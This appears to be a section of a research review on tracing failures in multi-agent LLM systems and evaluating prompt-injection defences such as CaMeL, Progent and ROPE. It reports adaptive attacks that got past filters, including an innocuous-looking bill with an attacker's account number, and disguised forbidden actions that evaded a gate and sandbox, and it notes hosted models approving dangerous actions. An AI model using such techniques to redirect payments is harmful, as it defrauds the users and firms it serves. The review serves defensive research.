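Much of the work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, some designed automatically and others by hand. Experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each run. At first, models identified the exact step at fault in 25.5 percent of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

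The two recent methods with the best results are the one in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) and CHIEF, an earlier method they compare it with. In Bakish and colleagues' system, one model turns the log into a graph whose links show where a later step reused faulty work from an earlier one. Another model starts near the visible failure and follows the links backwards, checking each against the original log. The table gives the percentage of failures attributed correctly when the investigating model didn't know the right answer to the original task.

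| Method and model | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Hand-crafted systems: agent | Hand-crafted systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt, Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Adaptive graph, Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

These are large improvements on the first results, but the best tool still picked the wrong step in nearly half of the failures in generated systems and in 70 percent of those in hand-crafted ones. On the generated systems, though, it came within three steps of the right one 84 percent of the time.

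Bakish and colleagues also tested how much the layout of a log matters, which bears more directly on whether division helps. They grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the words. On the generated systems, this raised step accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 percent with Sonnet 4 and from 19.8 to 45.2 percent with DeepSeek V3.2. With Opus 5, step accuracy rose only from 46.4 to 48.8 percent (three more logs out of 125), and accuracy in naming the agent fell by four points.

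Clear boundaries in a log can therefore help a weaker model a great deal, while a stronger one seems to find most of them without help. However, the highest step accuracy came from graphs in which a model chose the boundaries afterwards, separately for each log. A tool could do the same with a single agent's log, so the experiment supports organising logs more than dividing the system.

### How far to trust the scores

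A failure-attribution tool can score well without reading the log if the labelled errors tend to occur at similar positions, because it can guess a position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* calls this the main confound in step attribution and reports the gain over a guess based on position.

Training on a benchmark's labels also risks teaching a model a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested models trained on the ALFAgent benchmark. The models scored at least 99.7 percent, but they had learned to find where the recorded reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more task-related reasoning after that point, scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Bakish and colleagues' method doesn't train on the benchmark, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

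Some failures also have no single correct attribution. In the earlier example of the £12,500 payment, the extractor added a zero and the assessor ignored the mismatch with the order. Correcting either fault would have stopped the payment. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 289 runs that allows several attributions for each failure and includes the annotators' reasons.

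*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by creating the failures deliberately. The researchers replay the start of a successful run exactly, then introduce a controlled error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep the run only if the error makes it fail, so they know which step caused the failure. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from single-agent and multi-agent systems.

It could therefore support a comparison between the two, but accuracy in naming the responsible agent would not be a fair measure. The answer is trivial and uninformative when there is only one agent, whereas naming one of six components narrows a developer's search considerably. *DeFA* (2026), which tests an attribution method on 300 of these runs, reports this accuracy only for the multi-agent ones. A useful comparison would measure how quickly people find and repair the same fault in both kinds of system.

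### Failures between components

Dividing a system also creates points where information can be lost. Cemri and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that asks a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent doesn't pass on the required username format, the supervisor doesn't ask for it, and the login fails repeatedly. An auditor could read every message between them and still miss the cause, because neither agent mentioned the format.

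Cemri and colleagues read the logs closely and defined 14 types of failure in three categories. They then used a language model to label 1,642 runs. Its labels agreed well with the human experts', scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shares below are sums of the figures for the individual types. They add up to about 100 percent, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of all runs.

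| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Not asking for clarification, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving wrong results |

Many of the failures in the middle row could also occur in a single agent, which can drift off the task or act against its own reasoning. Those two types account for 20.6 of the row's 32.4 percentage points. The types that most clearly require several agents, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, account for only 2.75 points. Cemri and colleagues studied no single agents for comparison, so their data can't show how many failures were caused by dividing the system.

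Their results are more informative about diagnosis. When information is missing from an agent's answer, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped it from the agent's context. These faults need different repairs but can look the same in a log. An attack can also look like an ordinary fault. *LumiMAS* (2025) matches the effects of indirect prompt injection to Cemri and colleagues' fault types, including drifting off the task, withholding information and ignoring other agents. An investigator therefore can't tell from one of these symptoms alone whether an attack took place.

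A checker's approval in a log is also weaker evidence than it appears. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a chess program passed review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) counted the same failure types in runs of newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent.

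Pipelines with strict context separation may fail in different ways from the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those systems share a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that keep separate contexts have no shared conversation history to lose, but one agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. This failure leaves almost no trace in the messages, because the agent never sends a request to the one that could have helped.

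### Tracing an injected instruction

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. For security, it matters more whether an investigator can trace a harmful action back to the hostile text that caused it. *AgentTracer* (2026) presents a tool that locates the source of an indirect prompt injection after an incident and reconstructs the chain of actions that followed.

No published study appears to compare how well people or tools trace an injected instruction in a divided pipeline and in a single agent, though the field is growing quickly and one may exist. The structure of these systems suggests that the answer would depend on how the pipeline is divided. With typed messages and provenance labels, an investigator could trace a thief's account number back from the bank payment to the extractor and then to the email that contained it. With a single agent, the investigator would have to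 consider everything the agent had read before the payment.

A pipeline that passes free text between agents could be harder to investigate than a single agent. Each agent may rephrase a hostile instruction, so that by the fourth or fifth message it no longer resembles the original email and may seem to come from a trusted planner. Saving every input would preserve the evidence, but an investigator would still have to recognise the same instruction in several forms.

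A partitioned pipeline is easier to interpret if code limits what each component reads and sends, because an auditor can then see which values a decision could have depended on. But the messages between components don't reliably show why a model made that decision. Current studies also don't show that investigators find faults or injected instructions more easily in partitioned pipelines than in single agents.

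## Does the protection survive adaptive attackers, and what does it cost?

A company mainly wants a pipeline that blocks bad payments, because an investigator can trace them only after the money has gone. Most evidence that pipelines block such payments comes from benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker revises attacks that fail.

Suppose a designer tests a filter for the invoice assistant on 600 hostile emails that all use the same template. A filter that recognises only the template would block all 600, and so would one that recognises hostile intent in any wording. The designer would need differently worded emails to distinguish the two.

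In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, assuming an attacker who knows the design and can use a lot of computing power. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a later model from the same line of work as SecAlign, rose from 2 percent under a fixed attack to 96 percent, and StruQ failed in every case they tried. PIGuard, a filter, did somewhat better, but attacks on it still succeeded 71 percent of the time.

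An automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected subset of scenarios, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against determined people.

All twelve defences depend on a model to notice or ignore hostile text. None uses ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, as CaMeL does, so the results don't show that enforced separation would fail in the same way. An attacker facing CaMeL has to cause harm through an action the code permits, which may be much harder than fooling a detector. But the results still mean that a low attack success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence for any defence, including CaMeL.

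### Enforced separation on AgentDojo

Most tests of enforced separation use AgentDojo, the benchmark of 97 simulated tasks on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. In each of its four settings, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The banking setting, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 attack cases, and the four settings together have 629. In each case, the benchmark places hostile text in something the agent will read, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The standard attack wraps every goal in the same generic message, so the 629 cases vary a good deal in what the attacker wants but very little in wording.

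*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the results reported by CaMeL's designers. Running on OpenAI's o3, CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The security result doesn't cover misleading summaries, which CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude from its aims.

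Seven percentage points is a modest loss, but other researchers have measured larger losses with other models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison for Twin Agent, which gave CaMeL fewer attempts at each plan, CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks completed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. The 77 percent figure probably shows what CaMeL can do with a strong planner and shouldn't be taken as typical.

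### An attempt to get past Progent

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. The agent still chooses its own actions, but Progent checks every tool call against rules on which tools and arguments are allowed. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and can revise them as the agent reads new material, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model. In the Progent paper's own tests, the system cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and adaptive attacks on the rule-writing model succeeded between about 0.5 and 4.2 percent of the time.

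Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and their results have not been peer reviewed. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. They wrote an adaptive attack by hand to convince the rule-writing model that the harmful action was a routine part of the job. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

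| Setting | Undefended, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Messaging | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The undefended agent never obeyed the attacker in the office tasks, so those tasks lower all three averages without testing Progent's protection. Without them, the averages would be about 39, 6 and 4 percent. The reduction is still large, and it varied little between runs.

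The low rate may owe as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence, so it does not show that Progent is safer against an attacker who knows about it. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording that made the action look routine to the rule-writing model also made it less compelling to the agent. They did not test a stronger agent, an attack that a program had optimised using the model's internals, or an attack that uses only the tools Progent has already allowed. The last omission matters most for the invoice assistant, since a thief who supplies a false account number needs only the payment tool.

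Under the fixed attack, the defence reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Completion of banking tasks was unaffected, but completion of office tasks fell from 56.3 to 28.5 percent with no security benefit, because no attacks on those tasks had succeeded without the defence. Some of this may be due to the small model that wrote the rules, since the Progent paper used GPT-4o to write them.

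### A more persistent attacker

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' study has more chances to adapt. A language model rewrites each hostile text over six rounds. After each round it receives only the text's success rate, and it isn't told which defence the agent is using. An attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool the user never asked for or uses a permitted tool with the attacker's values, so the test covers some data influence as well as control influence.

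With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rewriting attacker succeeded 52.4 percent of the time when there was no defence. Rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 percent, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. Against DRIFT, which plans the agent's actions in advance but asks a model to judge departures from the plan, the rate rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent. Against Progent, the rewriting attacker succeeded 7.7 percent of the time, no better than the fixed attack.

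One of the attacks that beat PIGuard was an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account number on it. It contained no sentence that read as an order, so the filter passed it unchanged and the agent paid the bill.

CaMeL and another system, ROPE, check where a value came from. ROPE blocks a sensitive tool call if an important argument comes from untrusted content rather than from the user. Rewriting the bill doesn't change where the account number came from, so Ma and colleagues argue that no rewording can get past either system as long as its policies are correct. ROPE also did well in the team's tests, but several team members helped design it.

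They also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content. "Change my address", followed by the full address, specifies everything. "Pay this bill" names the action but leaves the amount and the payee to a file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini followed the fixed attack in 43.3 percent of cases for the first kind of request, 63.9 percent for the second and 87.5 percent for the third. With PIGuard, the rate under the adaptive attack also rose, from 17.3 percent for fully specified requests to 54.2 percent for open ones.

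Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 percent for all three kinds of request on the study's three main models. But only four of the 57 tasks left the action open, so the rates for that kind are rough. Progent and DRIFT achieved some of this safety by allowing only tools that read data, and an agent limited to those tools can't complete a to-do list that asks it to send messages.

Filters can also interfere with ordinary tasks. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the PIGuard filter reduced the share completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

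This is the best evidence so far for enforced separation under adaptive attack, but the attacker is much weaker than Nasr and colleagues'. It has six rounds, no knowledge of the defence and no human help. To save money, the researchers also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a different supporting model from the one in the final test. They describe the resulting rates as lower bounds on what an attacker with access to the real configuration could achieve.

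A newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), tested adaptations of Progent and of CaMeL's central idea on agents that run shell commands, and neither measurably improved security. The CaMeL adaptation was only a gate on commands, without the original interpreter or quarantined model, and the paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations. A company that copies one part of CaMeL therefore can't assume it will get the full system's protection.

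### Tasks that change as the agent works

AgentDojo favours CaMeL because most of its tasks suit a plan made in advance. The tasks are short, averaging 3.5 steps, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of the 97 that require the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20, because they asked more broadly whether the planner has to see any data.

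AgentDyn is a benchmark designed to be hard for this defence. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, managing code repositories and everyday errands, and take 7.1 steps on average. In every task, the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first. The table shows results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's fixed attack.

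| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 (a filter) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks and suffered no successful attacks with any of the four main models in the study. Because it completed no tasks, the absence of successful attacks is not evidence of security. The failure to complete tasks isn't surprising, since CaMeL commits to a plan and the researchers built every task to defeat such plans. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the approvals that CaMeL's policies can request. The study shows how CaMeL performs when every task is of the kind it handles worst, but not how common such tasks are in real work.

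Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because doing so would have required writing extensive policies for each group of tasks. This work is a drawback of CaMeL that benchmark scores don't measure.

Progent's result is more surprising, because Progent can revise its rules during a task. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of tools, which averages 33 per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. The rule-writing model misjudges which tools the agent will need, and over a long task these mistakes accumulate until it has blocked almost everything useful. The loss varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25.0 percent of the tasks with Progent and 51.7 percent without it.

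Enforcement in code doesn't have to reduce task completion this much. In Ma and colleagues' run of AgentDyn on GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3 percent of tasks with ROPE and 46.7 percent with no defence, and the adaptive attack succeeded against ROPE 2.9 percent of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE lowered completion more, from 36.7 to 25.0 percent. ROPE may interfere less because it only has to check the origin of the values that matter, not predict which tools the agent will use. However, this evidence comes from people who helped to build ROPE.

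Li and colleagues conclude instead that training the model is the more practical defence. Meta SecAlign completed 55.0 percent of AgentDyn's tasks and limited attack success to 9.0 percent, a better balance than any of the systems that restrict actions. But Li and colleagues used a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues defeated the same defence 96 percent of the time on AgentDojo with an adaptive one. Meta SecAlign's advantage on AgentDyn may not last once attackers adapt to it.

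### A gate between the agent and the computer

All these tests start with hostile text that the agent may or may not obey. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) instead assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. A planner drafts actions, a gate written in ordinary code approves or refuses them, an executor runs only the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't edit the gate, its policy or the log.

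Jing finalized the benchmark's 313 cases before testing any version of the system. They include 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden action. When the agent could act directly, 98.3 percent of these attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 30.8 percent with the gate and the rest of the architecture, and to 7.7 percent when the operating system also confined the agent to a sandbox. The sandbox therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the gate had missed, and a company that installed only the gate would see a success rate well above 7.7 percent.

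The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6 percent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because these five weren't the ones the simulation had predicted. One of them deleted a file on a different disk from the folder where the agent was supposed to work.

The system wrongly refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 22 percent. Jing traces these refusals to inconsistent settings, under which the gate allowed work in a temporary folder but the sandbox then blocked it. Careful configuration could reduce such refusals.

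For comparison, Jing had three hosted models judge a sample of the same cases, with prompts telling them to seek approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5 allowed 89.8 percent of the disguised actions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. These figures overstate how reckless the models were, because Jing counts a request for approval as permission even though the prompts told the models to ask. Jing assumes that a lone agent would approve its own request. About a third of Astra's decisions across all cases were requests for approval.

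The models were also inconsistent. Jing gave each model every case five times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. An attacker can therefore benefit from repeating an attempt against the models, but not against the gate, which always gives the same answer to the same action under the same policy.

The gate had bugs, however. An early version approved a file but didn't detect if someone replaced its contents before it ran. Another version let the agent use one approval repeatedly. Jing found four defects, all by running attacks rather than reviewing the design. The final benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attacker might find another defect.

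### Delay and quality without an attacker

Dividing an agent also affects its work on the great majority of tasks, which nobody attacks. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, compared three designs using GPT-4o: a single agent; a planner and an executor with a shared memory; and a planner, an executor and a memory on separate servers. Each design did 15 tasks at each of six levels of distraction.

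| Design | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71 s | 231 s | 3.24× |
| Planner and executor, shared memory | 108 s | 244 s | 2.26× |
| Fully separate | 189 s | 260 s | 1.38× |

The single agent was fastest at both ends of the range, but the fully separate design slowed down least, which the slides present as an advantage of separation at scale. If both times grew linearly, the separate design would become faster than the single agent at about 31 distractors, more than the study tested.

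The single agent also did better on all five measures of quality when there was little distraction. The largest gap was in the accuracy of the values passed to tools, where it scored 8.08 out of 10 against 7.12 for the fully separate design. Its planning score was 4.77 against 4.63, a difference too small to mean much with 15 tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* interprets the results as a trade-off between rich context and stable performance. Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o used its own record of earlier steps as a kind of reasoning, which a planner can't do if it never sees that record.

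Sompalle judged the design with shared memory the worst of the three. It was best on none of the five quality measures, and 94.29 percent of its tool calls succeeded. Its times fell between those of the other two designs, so that judgement is based on quality. This design is close to role separation alone, because its components have different jobs but share a memory. Passing work between them adds delay without giving the planner a cleaner context, and hostile text could also reach the planner from the executor through the shared memory.

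All three designs eventually completed every task, so the losses in this study were in time and accuracy. Separation can reduce the number of tasks completed even when nobody attacks, as *ORBIT* found with its summaries. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might lose less.

### Which tasks can bear the cost

The protection limits the agent least when the request fixes the actions and the important values come from the user or a trusted record. Changing an address that the user has typed out is an easy case. Paying Harlow Paper is nearly as easy if the company has the supplier's account on file, because only the amount has to come from the email. The hardest case is an errand where each next step depends on instructions on a web page, and on AgentDyn the strictest system couldn't complete any such tasks.

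The stakes matter as much as the kind of task. Imagine that one bill in a thousand is hostile, that a successful attack costs £12,500, and that a defence cuts the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The defence then saves an average of

0.001 × 0.20 × £12,500 = £2.50 per bill

If the defence makes a bill-paying assistant fail on an additional 18 percent of legitimate bills, which a clerk must then pay by hand, it is worth having as long as the clerk's work costs less than about £14 for each bill paid by hand. For an assistant that sorts newsletters, where a successful attack might cost £50, the same defence saves one penny per message, which justifies almost no extra failures.

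A defence saves less when the model is more robust. If the model follows the instructions in only 2 percent of hostile bills, roughly what some developers report for their best models after repeated attempts, a defence can save at most 25p per bill, and the clerk's work would have to cost less than about £1.40. This assumes that attacks stay as rare and as successful as they are in tests. But an attacker who finds one bill that works can send it to every company with the same assistant, and a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts would stop every copy.

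Enforced separation has withstood adaptive attacks much better than filters have, but researchers have tried only a few, fairly weak attacks on it. None combined full knowledge of the defence with the resources used to defeat the twelve earlier defences. The protection can reduce the share of tasks completed by as little as a few percentage points when the steps are known in advance, but it can make an agent almost useless when the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads.
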